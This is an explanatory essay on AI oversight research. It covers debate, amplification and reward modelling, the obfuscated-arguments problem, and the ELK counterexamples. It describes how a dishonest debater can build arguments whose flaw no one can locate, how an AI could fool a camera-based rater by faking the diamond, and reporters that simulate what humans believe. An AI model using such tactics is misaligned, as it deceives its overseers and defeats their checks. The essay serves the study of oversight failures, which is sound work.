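# Problems found late in AI oversight research, and what they imply about problems not yet found

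## What oversight schemes promised and what counts as a problem found late

Scalable oversight is a field of AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. The term's meaning has shifted slightly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2016 definition about making a limited amount of human oversight go far enough in training, and a 2022 definition about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, the field's best-known proposals, all appeared in 2018. Over the following years, researchers found serious problems with these plans, including obfuscated arguments (long arguments for a false conclusion, with a flaw that neither debater can locate) and a set of counterexamples on eliciting latent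 knowledge (ELK). ELK is the problem of training a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the report.

It is hard to say how heavily AI companies rely on such schemes. Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate and is now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that the leading labs' plans probably combine character training, some version of scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Both can be true, since labs may plan to use scalable oversight on future systems without using it to train current ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists debate among the common approaches but cautions that it might not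 scale to superhuman systems.

### Why people cannot simply grade the work

When a task has no automatic score, developers can ask people to rate a system's outputs and train the system towards high ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, compares using raters who can't to hiring a physicist and paying by how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist then has no reason to do the hard work of being right. The account also describes a real case in which an agent in a three-dimensional simulator learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the flat video clip that the rater saw.

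When an AI system is weaker than its overseer, mistakes are recoverable because a person can read the transcript, see what went wrong, fix it and try again. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that smarter systems are harder to oversee because this source of ground truth is lost when flaws may be too subtle for the person to catch. The flaws that get through are also a biased sample. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do alignment research, their undetected mistakes are concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

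Waiting for results is usually not an option either. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of designing a public transit system, where each new data point about long-term outcomes would arrive after a ten-year delay. The usual substitute is a short-term measure such as users' reported satisfaction, but a system that optimises hard for reported satisfaction may manipulate the users.

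Asking a system to explain itself may not be enough, because the full explanation may be enormous. Irving makes this point in an interview with Filan (2022), *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, noting that a model's reasons can draw on the whole internet or on a very long stretch of thought. Overseers need a procedure that picks out a small part of the explanation, such that checking it tells them something about the rest.

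### The three proposals of 2018

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a scheme in which two AI systems debate before a human judge. Both systems see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge then decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and one side's win is the other's loss. The scheme depends on a claim, which the authors describe as empirical, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

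*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One system writes a large code change, and another reviews it and alleges that a function returns a wrong value. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes only one step, a call to an outside library, and the disagreement narrows to which version of the library is running in production. A human judge can look that up without understanding the code change. The judge sees one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, and the path is informative because each side had every incentive to steer it to the other's weakest point.

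Iterated amplification has no opponent. A person receives a hard question, splits it into easier ones, hands those to several copies of the current model and combines the answers. Developers then train the model to predict the combined answer directly, and the improved model helps with the next round. Christiano and colleagues split the transit question roughly like this:

- Which of two designs for a transit system is better?
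  - How useful is each design?
    - Which routes or groups of riders does it serve badly?
    - How much capacity does it have at the bottlenecks?
  - What does each design cost in total?
    - What did comparable projects cost to build, and how does this one differ?
    - What will maintenance cost over time?
  - What could go wrong with each design?

The person still has to weigh usefulness against cost, which is where human values enter the training. The split need not be a good one, as long as a person with several copies of the model does at least slightly better than one copy alone. The model then has something to learn from, and the process can repeat. The 2018 experiments did not test this key assumption. They used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written program took the person's place. The paper acknowledged that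 the experiments gave no evidence on whether people can split up interesting real-world questions.

Recursive reward modelling applies a similar idea to grading. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) start with a model that learns to predict a user's ratings and an agent that trains against those predictions. Agents trained this way on narrow tasks then help the user rate the next agent. To judge an AI-written fantasy novel, for instance, the user would have assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the development of the characters, each of which is easier than writing the book. The scheme needs evaluation to be easier than production, which is a stated assumption of the paper. It also needs small errors in the assistants not to grow as levels are added, and the paper leaves open whether they would.

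Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are related schemes. Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as an instance of iterated amplification. Irving and colleagues came upon debate while trying to understand amplification better, and argued that the two are approximately equivalent. A problem with one scheme is therefore quite likely to be a problem with the others, so counting problems separately for each scheme is misleading.

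### The formal promise of debate

Debate, unlike the other schemes, had a theorem behind it. The theorem uses complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Three of these classes are relevant here.

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. MA (named for Merlin, the prover, and Arthur, the checker) is the class of questions where, if the answer is yes, there is a proof of polynomial length that a polynomial-time checker with access to random numbers will very probably accept. If the answer is no, the checker will very probably reject any supposed proof. P lies inside MA, which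 lies inside PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H* and asked what the judge could decide as the debate got longer. On its own, *H* can answer only questions in P. If one debater, Alice, may supply evidence *x* for *H* to check, the reachable class grows to NP, the questions whose "yes" answers have short checkable proofs. If her opponent Bob may reply with *y*, Alice wins when there is an *x* such that *H* accepts whatever *y* Bob chooses, or in symbols

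∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

where *q* is the question. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". With polynomially many turns the class becomes the whole of PSPACE, by a standard textbook result. Hence the theorem: for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in the debate gives the right answer.

Their example shows how little the judge has to do. The question is how many prime numbers there are below 2^*n*. Alice states a total and how many of those primes lie in the lower half of the range, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half he picks, and after *n* rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. Apart from that test, the judge only adds and subtracts.

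To point at the correct half, Bob has to know how many primes it really contains, and the best algorithm cited for counting them takes somewhat more than 2^(*n*/2) steps. For *n* = 400, the debate ends in about 400 rounds, but Bob needs at least 2^200 steps, a number with 61 digits. The theorem still holds because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computation. It also assumes a judge who never makes mistakes.

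Irving and colleagues called the complexity results analogies, said they did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE, and listed both idealisations under future work. The broader hope was that trained debaters could represent big arguments compactly and unpack only the part in dispute. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano later judged that hope too optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters are themselves limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. In practice, that means arguments short enough for a debater to write out in full, whereas the original hope had covered exponentially larger ones.

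Evidence from practice could not have settled the matter in 2018 because there was hardly any. The debate paper reported one experiment, in which two debaters argued over which digit a handwritten image showed by revealing one pixel at a time to an automatic judge. With six pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. The gain was sizeable, but the debaters chose their moves using a search with full access to the judge, and the experiment involved no verbal reasoning that a debater could obscure.

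### Which problems count as late

A conceptual problem is a reason a scheme could fail even if its developers built it exactly as described, whereas an engineering fault is a defect in how they built it. For example, many of the judges Barnes and Christiano recruited online were inattentive or reasoned poorly, an engineering fault that led the team to introduce a screening test. Irving told Reed that current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial back-and-forth. That weakness is most likely an engineering fault too, since stronger models may not have it.

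Irving and colleagues described debate's difficulty with random processes in their original paper, so it does not count as a problem found late. It appears in a section with ten reasons to worry, and they left it open. Debate can check a long simulation by halving it repeatedly, as with the primes, provided each step has one correct outcome. If the steps involve chance, Alice can choose the random noise so that every step looks plausible while the final result is wildly improbable, and Bob has no false step to point at. Careful programming cannot remove this difficulty, so the problem is conceptual.

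Some problems fall between engineering and conceptual. For example, the theorem assumed judges who make no errors, but human judges have biases. Bias is an engineering problem if training or selection can produce good enough judges, and a conceptual one if no human could ever be good enough. The 2018 paper called this an empirical question, which seems right, but it means that the problem may not be classifiable until the experiments are done.

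Dating a problem also requires care, because every problem has at least three dates: when somebody first mentioned it, when researchers recognised it as serious, and when somebody first published an answer. For obfuscated arguments, these dates are years apart.

The first mention may date from May 2018, when the original debate paper asked whether a debater might slip in a hidden flaw that the other side fails to point out. Barnes and colleagues were more specific in their account of late 2019, which lists arguments too big for either debater to understand as the next problem to work on. Recognition came at the end of 2020, when Barnes and Christiano reported that they had no fix and that the problem might be an important limit on both debate and amplification. They credited Irving and others with raising the general issue several years earlier. Their new finding was that dishonest human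 debaters could frequently produce such arguments in a form that was hard to tell from honest play. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gave a first formal answer in November 2023. It works with debaters of limited computing power, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the debaters have to write out the whole argument. In June 2026, Irving told Reed that there was still no good solution.

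The same problem is about two and a half years late if dated by its recognition, five and a half if dated by its first answer, and not late at all on the most generous reading of "first mention". Recognition is probably the most useful of the three dates for judging how well researchers notice problems in their own field. An early mention in a long list of worries may change nobody's plans, and the date of an answer depends more on how hard the problem was to fix than on how hard it was to see. A late-found problem is therefore a conceptual problem whose seriousness researchers recognised a year or more after the scheme it affects was published, and its lag is the time between publication and recognition. The one-year line is a convention, and deciding when a problem was "recognised as serious" takes judgement. Using first mentions instead would make the list much shorter.

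A problem found late could mean that one fewer remains, or that researchers should expect more of them. Suppose someone in 2019 thought that debate would probably work, and then read about obfuscated arguments at the end of 2020. They might reason that debate had a fixed number of problems, and that one of these was now known and could be worked on. Or they might notice that the assumption behind the problem had been in print since the first paper on debate, and that very capable people, including those who wrote it, still took two and a half years to recognize how serious it was. That would give them little reason to think the search was nearly over.

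## Obfuscated arguments, found in experiments with human debaters

The 2018 case for debate rested on a theorem about ideal debaters and an experiment with images of digits, neither of which involved people arguing in words. In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI began running debates in which people played the parts of the AI systems. Two debaters who knew physics argued before a judge who didn't. One honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. If a dishonest person could reliably beat an equally skilled honest one, a trained AI system could presumably learn to do the same.

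The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to work out whether the water level will rise, fall or stay the same when the ice melts. The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong and that the debaters could answer and explain. A puzzle about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed the answer but nobody on the team could explain it.

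At first, the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with that of workers who had seen no debate, or only one side's explanation. The workers tended to rush, but the debates still didn't work reliably when the team brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour doing so. The team then replaced the statistical comparison with a simpler and much harder target. Judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In theory, honesty has a systematic advantage in debate, which a small average improvement over a baseline would not have shown. The new target also let the team quickly run a few debates, find out why one had failed, change the rules and try again.

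### Problems that new rules could fix

Barnes and Christiano published the results of this process in December 2020, listing the problems they had met and the rule they adopted for each.

The first problem was that a dishonest debater could evade questions in free text by ignoring them, pretending not to understand them or replying with new ones. The judge soon lost track of which objections were still open. The fix was a set format in which both debaters make a few short claims and object to each other's, and the next round is about just one of the disputed claims. Whoever wins the final round, which should be about something very narrow, wins the debate.

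This format allowed arguments whose claims were all true but together gave a false impression. The honest debater had to pick one claim to attack, but no single claim was wrong. The team therefore added a question to every round about which answer the claims support, which the honest debater could choose to debate instead. The team also began asking judges which of two answers was better, rather than whether claims were true, because some claims ("the king of France is bald") are neither clearly true nor false.

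Another problem was looping. If the debater who picks the next topic is chosen at random, a dishonest debater can keep returning to the same question, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can settle. Under the new rules, a debater loses a small part of their score each time they pick the topic. Barnes explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can lose points several times on the way to it, then win and recover them. A dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument loses points each time and never finds a mistake. The rule therefore works only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is.

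The team switched to a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities, because giving the win to whichever debater turns out closer can reward overconfidence. Suppose that a claim is 98% likely to be true, the honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the closer debater wins, the dishonest one wins 98% of the time. With a logarithmic score, for example, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points relative to the honest one when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, an average loss of roughly 0.09.

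A related trick uses answers that depend on each other. The dishonest debater argues that A and B are both true, so the honest answer must be wrong. The honest debater may know that A and B can't both be true but not know which one is false. Giving each a 50% probability doesn't express this, because both could still be true. The new rules let debaters state conditional probabilities, so the honest debater can say that A is 50% likely and that B is 0% likely if A is true.

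Some fixes concerned only the experiment. To get judges who could reason but didn't know the subject, the team accepted online judges who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Debaters could also ask a "question-definer", who hadn't seen the debate, what the wording of a puzzle meant.

### Cross-examination

Ambiguous language was a harder problem, and the fix for it is probably the project's most original idea. In one of the iceberg debates, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that any water spills. If "the iceberg" includes the air bubble, spilling would follow, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater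 waits to see which step the opponent challenges, then chooses the meaning under which that step holds. An honest debater can explain the trick but has only 250 characters to do it, and Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably.

Barnes told Filan that she first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but the debate could go in far too many directions for that to work. Christiano seems to have mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later.

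With AI debaters, it is easy to check what an earlier statement meant. Developers save a copy of the system each time it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what it meant. The copy has no information about which step is under attack, so it can't choose a meaning to protect that step. If it always gives the same answer, the honest debater attacks whichever step that meaning makes false. If its answers vary, the honest debater asks perhaps ten times and shows the judge two conflicting answers.

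Human debaters can't be copied, so they needed a substitute for a saved copy. When an answer surprised the opponent, the debate could return to the point where the disputed phrase first appeared and continue from there. This requires some good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back. In another version, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers the question.

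Cross-examination also made debate more powerful in theory. It expanded the class of questions that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. But the 2020 result, like the original 2018 theorem, assumed debaters with unlimited computation.

### One flaw that neither debater can find

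The problem that no rule fixed had already appeared in 2019, in a debate where Barnes played both sides. The question was whether water would squirt equally far from two pipes. As the honest debater, she argued that without friction it would have to, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she cited the Bernoulli principle. Pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, which seemed to imply that one pipe had a higher pressure and so a longer jet. In her honest role, Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't say which step was at fault. Debate is supposed to spare judges from weighing two large arguments against each other, because they can't do that well in fields they don't know. The honest side therefore couldn't rely on the judge simply finding the perpetual-motion argument more convincing.

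Barnes and Christiano describe an obfuscated argument as one in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which steps are bad. A few bad steps are enough to invalidate the argument, and it has too many steps for a simple search to find them. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

An example from formal logic shows how cheaply a debater can produce such an argument. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false statement F. They choose some statement A that neither debater can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false, and they make two claims:

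- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F (read "A implies F")

Together, claims 1 and 2 would prove F. In logic, "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false. Since F is false, claim 1 is false if A is false, and claim 2 is false if A is true. So exactly one claim is false, but neither debater knows which.

The honest debater now has to challenge one, and guesses claim 1. The dishonest debater picks another unsettled statement, B, and defends A with two more claims:

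- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

If A is true, both of these are true, and the honest debater has gone down a branch that contains no mistake at all. If A is false, exactly one of them is false: 1.1 if B is true, and 1.2 if B is false. Had the honest debater challenged claim 2 instead, the dishonest debater would have split it in the same way, using a third statement C:

- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

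Exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The claims have a slightly odd form so that a true claim only ever splits into true claims, which keeps the number of mistakes at one however large the argument gets. If the dishonest debater defended A with plain B and "B implies A", B might be false even when A was true, and the argument would then contain an extra mistake for the honest debater to find.

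After *k* rounds of splitting, the tree has 2^*k* claims at the bottom, called leaves, and one of them is false. For *k* = 20 there are 1,048,576 leaves. Suppose a judge can settle any single leaf correctly. A judge who checks 1,000 leaves at random will find the false one about 0.1% of the time. In an ordinary debate, which follows a single path, the honest debater guesses at every fork and reaches the false leaf about once in a million debates. To have an even chance of finding it, the judge would have to check half the leaves, which would take about four years of full-time work at one leaf a minute. The dishonest debater needs only one new statement per round, or twenty in all, because the debate follows only one path.

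The scoring rule for probabilities doesn't help much here. At the leaf, the dishonest debater says the claim is certainly true, while the honest debater gives it a probability of 99.9999%. The claim is true in nearly every debate.

In ordinary language, the recipe is looser. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim should be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it, and sound like something an honest debater would say. They then argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and repeat. If the opponent challenges something that happens to be true, the dishonest debater is defending the truth from then on. Otherwise they accumulate false statements that they are allowed to assume, and with enough of those they can easily argue for almost anything.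 Barnes and Christiano published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, the recipe worked for every physics question they had been studying.

They also gave an example about factoring, though they did not expect it to be a real problem. The question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors. RSA-2048 is a very large number, the product of two primes that nobody knew at the time. The honest debater runs a test showing that the number is not prime and gives a short proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater claims that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it, choosing X so that the two claims look equally doubtful. At least one claim must be false, but an honest debater who could always say which one would be able to factor RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof of the test must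 contain a mistake too, at some step they can't identify.

This example is too easy to spot because the two arguments are so different. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. The opponent should have been able to point out any mistake in the proof, but nobody should expect an honest debater to find the factors. Judges could then reject all arguments that rest on a problem known to be intractable. The physics examples are more worrying because they contain no such warning sign. Barnes told Filan that a debater could just make a lot of confusing claims about physics.

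### Why the judge cannot tell the difference

Judges can't solve the problem by distrusting long arguments in which a single mistake would be fatal, because honest arguments are often like that too. Barnes and Christiano drew two partial trees for honest arguments about their physics questions. With less than half of each tree filled in, there were already around 30 claims. Where the debaters disagreed about a leaf, their probabilities for it were at most about as far apart as 100% and 96%. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. In one of the iceberg trees, the honest debater would probably have lost if the debate had reached one particular claim.

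The judge needs a policy for cases where a debater says that an argument contains a mistake but can't find it. If the judge trusts the argument, dishonest debaters can win with obfuscated arguments. If the judge trusts the complaint, dishonest debaters can defeat any long, true argument by making the same complaint about it. The second policy is safer because it leads to fewer false conclusions, but it prevents debate from settling most of the questions people would want to use it for.

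It might help if the honest debater could explain why an argument looks suspicious. One reader of the 2020 post suggested starting a second debate about this. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but that the reasons may be hard to defend. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach gets messy and another stays clean, without being able to prove it to a layperson. The judge, not just an expert, has to see that something is wrong. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might find an argument fishy because arguments from energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

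Barnes said in the same interview that the team had not robustly shown in experiments that people can construct such arguments. They had written a number of them, reviewed them and concluded that a person who practised could get good at it. She didn't think they had established this in a way that other people should necessarily believe, although she was pessimistic herself. The reader who suggested a second debate had also asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the mistake, and the answer was "Not systematically". The questions were few and came from a single book. Barnes and Christiano's claim that a dishonest debater can "frequently" construct such arguments therefore reflects the judgement of the people who constructed them, not a measured success rate.

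Brown-Cohen and colleagues say obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work, and infer that debates in some settings are likely to develop it. The Bernoulli debate supports that reading, since Barnes apparently found the problem there by accident. The published trees support it less well, because the team built them on purpose. The logic example shows, without relying on any experiment, that obfuscated arguments exist and take little effort to produce, at least where there are enough statements that neither debater can settle. The evidence is weaker on how easily people can disguise these arguments in ordinary language.

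It is also unclear how these results apply to AI debaters. Models might be better than people at constructing obfuscated arguments, so human experiments could understate the problem, as the reply to the reader mentioned. But Barnes also suggested to Filan that training for debate rewards a model for being able to explain its reasoning, and might make that reasoning more transparent to the model itself, which would make mistakes easier to find. Human experiments can't show which effect is larger.

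### What remains of the guarantee

For debaters limited to polynomial time, the guarantee covers only MA, rather than PSPACE, or NEXP with cross-examination, so a debater must be able to write out the whole argument. If debaters can do that, much of the debate procedure becomes unnecessary, because a model trained to imitate a human checker could read through every step. A reader proposed a similar scheme in which the debaters write full arguments in advance and then quote from each other's. The reply was that this would work, and was close to how one would probably run debate in practice. However, the work now grows with the size of the argument. In the logic example, a debate of 20 rounds was supposed to replace checking about a million leaves, all of which would now have to be checked.

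Robust arguments are an exception, because their conclusions hold unless many of their steps are wrong. Suppose a conclusion can be false only if at least 1% of the leaves are false. If the conclusion is false, a judge who checks 1,000 random leaves will then find a false one more than 99.99% of the time, compared with 0.1% in the logic example. Prover-estimator debate, a later protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, depends on a related condition.

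Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are either small enough or robust enough. They argue that human experts can justifiably be 90% confident in an answer much more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check at every step. Experts use concepts that shorten their reasoning, and they often trust those concepts because of experience rather than an argument from simpler principles. If the same is true of AI systems, debate won't be able to verify many of their well-founded answers. This seems plausible, though the experiments didn't measure how many questions have such answers.

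Barnes gave Filan an example of such knowledge. A model may believe something because a rule of thumb worked well on its training data. In principle, one debater could state the rule's accuracy on each half of the data, and the other could challenge one of these claims. But the debaters won't remember how the rule performed on each example, so neither would know which half to challenge. The obfuscated arguments problem arises here even though nobody designed a misleading argument.

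Christiano and Barnes turned to imitative generalisation, which aims to have the model write down what it has learned in a form that people can inspect. Barnes's example was a model that sorts photographs of dogs by breed. If all the huskies in the training data stand on snow, the model may learn to recognise snow. Developers would instead search for written instructions that help people label the training photographs correctly and that those people find plausible in advance. "A husky is a fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" would then beat "a husky is a picture with a lot of snow". By April 2021 Barnes had stopped working on debate. She told Filan that the researchers had no version of imitative generalisation that seemed likely to work, although it seemed the right sort of direction. The main difficulty was finding a form for the instructions that people can understand and that developers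 can optimise about as easily as a neural network.

Iterated amplification has much the same problem, even though it involves no dishonest opponent. Suppose that a person uses it to find out whether RSA-2048 is prime, and splits the question into a thousand smaller ones, each about whether a certain range contains a prime factor. The model doesn't know, so its best guess for every range is "no", which is right for at least 998 of them because the number has only two prime factors. The person combines these answers and wrongly concludes that the number is prime. In general, amplification has a counterpart to an obfuscated argument when a question is split in a way that includes subquestions the model can't answer. According to a reply under the post by Barnes and Christiano, a person can't always tell such a tree of subquestions from a good one without unpacking the entire tree. Its author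 promised a longer post on the subject, but another reader later looked for it and couldn't find it. The case against amplification is therefore less detailed than the case against debate, although the reasoning looks sound.

The problem still shapes research on debate. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can do no better than guess at random, and says that ways around the problem are being actively researched. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) calls the problem a major obstacle for earlier theoretical work and says that later protocols avoid it for some classes of problems.

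### How late the find was

Barnes and Christiano credit Irving and others with an earlier warning that good play can require more computation than the debaters have. They link to a document as an example, but readers couldn't open it, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it anticipated. Barnes also told Filan that the original debate paper had already made the point about intractable play.

The write-up of the 2019 experiments by Barnes and colleagues, public by February 2020, contains two abstract versions of the problem as well as the Bernoulli debate. In one, the honest debater can prove that an object with a certain property exists but can't find it. The dishonest debater denies that it exists and splits the possibilities into cases, and the honest debater has to guess which case to challenge. The factoring example of December 2020 has the same structure.

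The other version is about counting, and it is damaging because it resembles the prime-counting example that the 2018 paper used to show how debate works. Suppose both debaters know the true total but can only estimate the count in a smaller range unless that range is quite small. The dishonest debater claims a total that is too high by 8 and uses the estimates to spread the excess evenly over the two halves. The honest debater can't tell which half is wrong, so it picks one at random, and each choice drops about half of the remaining errors from the debate. After 13 rounds there are 8,192 small ranges. If the estimates are good, only about 8 of them contain errors, so the debate ends on a false count about 0.1% of the time. Most of the theory behind obfuscated arguments had therefore been published ten months before the post that made them well known.

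The later post added that the problem was probably general. The team could build intractable arguments for every physics question they were studying, and could find no rule that would exclude them without also excluding honest arguments. This made it harder to hope that judges would learn to reject such arguments, which one could until then reasonably have thought of as a special case, found mainly in cryptography and artificial counting problems.

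Some of the delay occurred because the OpenAI team began these experiments more than a year after the debate paper appeared. The order in which they met the problems probably mattered too. Barnes and Christiano note that obfuscated arguments are less obviously useful in free-text debates, where a dishonest debater can already be vague, change the subject or misinterpret the opponent. Obfuscation mattered more once the new rules had blocked these easier tactics. If this is common, a scheme that still fails for simple reasons may have deeper problems that no experiment has had a chance to reveal. But this is only one case, and the Bernoulli debate shows that people could run into the deeper problem while still working on the simpler ones.

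Dating recognition to the earlier write-up instead of the December 2020 post would cut the lag from about two and a half years to about 21 months. The later date seems better, because the earlier write-up treated large arguments as the next problem on a list, right after describing how a rule change had dealt with ambiguity.

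## Latent knowledge and the counterexamples found on paper

People found obfuscated arguments while debating physics puzzles, whereas the counterexamples on eliciting latent knowledge came from thought experiments alone. Christiano, Cotra and Xu set them out in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded. They assumed that debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling work as well as anyone could hope, and asked what might still go wrong. Christiano had already spent some time looking for obstacles to debate and amplification, and had come to think that the most severe ones would remain even if the methods worked that well.

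### The vault and its camera

The example is a building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery, because many of the possible sequences of actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. An AI system operates it instead. The system is built around a predictor, a model that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

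This search may find a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. Either plan would score as well as one that actually protected the diamond. More cameras would help for a while, but a capable enough system might get around them too. Christiano and his co-authors would rather avoid an arms race between people and their own security system.

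Another approach is to use information inside the predictor. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the predictor must somehow represent the fake or the picture in its calculations. Information that a model uses but does not output is called latent knowledge. The report does not formally define knowledge, but roughly, it counts a model as knowing a fact if some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks that fact and this makes its predictions more accurate. The report considers only plain questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

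To extract this knowledge, developers would add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. They would train it on scenes that people understand, such as those where a weak AI system runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They would hope that a reporter that answers easy questions correctly will also answer hard ones truthfully.

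### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables linked by arrows that show which depend directly on which. Given the values of some variables, one can infer probabilities for the others. The person's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net may instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is what is there.

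A truthful reporter, called the direct translator, would go through these points, find the diamond and choose the matching value in the person's net. The other possible reporter, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as the answer.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Do the training data include such cases? |
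|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake image | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

Write *s* for the predictor's internal state, *v* for the predicted video and *a* for the actions. The direct translator computes some function *D*(*s*), and the human simulator computes *H*(*v*, *a*). If the training data contain only cases that people judge correctly, then

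*D*(*s*) = *H*(*v*, *a*)

in every one of them. The training loss, a measure of how far the answers are from the labels, is therefore the same for both reporters. More data of the same kind won't separate them, and which one training produces will depend on something other than the data.

Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. The labels record what people believe, so the human simulator reproduces the mistakes, while the direct translator is penalised for answering those questions correctly. This point had already come up in the discussion of *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a post that preceded the ELK report. Another point in that discussion was that a reporter probably needs a good model of how people think to word its answers as a person would. If so, it will already have much of what it needs to simulate people.

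### When researchers first saw the problem

Christiano (2020) described almost the same pair of models in *Inaccessible Information* on 3 June 2020. He calls information accessible if people can check it directly, or if the simplest model of the things they can check also gets it right. What Alice will say is accessible, but what she is thinking may not be, even though a model that predicts her words well probably represents her thoughts.

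Christiano used M to denote a model that reports only accessible facts, and M\* to denote one that uses the same machinery to report truthfully on inaccessible facts. A third model, BAD, replaces every question with the question of which answer will make its trainer happiest. M\* needs extra machinery to put what it knows about Alice's thoughts into words, whereas BAD needs only the substitution, so it may well be simpler. Once M understands enough about its own training, BAD should get a loss at least as low as M\*. Christiano concluded, mostly for reasons like these, that amplification and debate were unlikely to be enough on their own.

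A month later he was much more hopeful. *Learning the prior*, which he published on 5 July 2020, contains the idea that became imitative generalisation. Developers search for a text *Z* of background assumptions that maximises

log Prior(*Z*) + Σ log *f*(*y* | *x*, *Z*),

where the sum runs over the training examples. Prior(*Z*) is how plausible people find the text before they see any data, and *f* predicts how likely they would think the outcome *y*, given the question *x*, if they took *Z* on trust. Christiano thought that such a readable text could resolve the problem of inaccessible information, and wrote that he now saw no candidate obstructions to amplification and debate, though a lot of work remained and the new idea might still fail for philosophical reasons.

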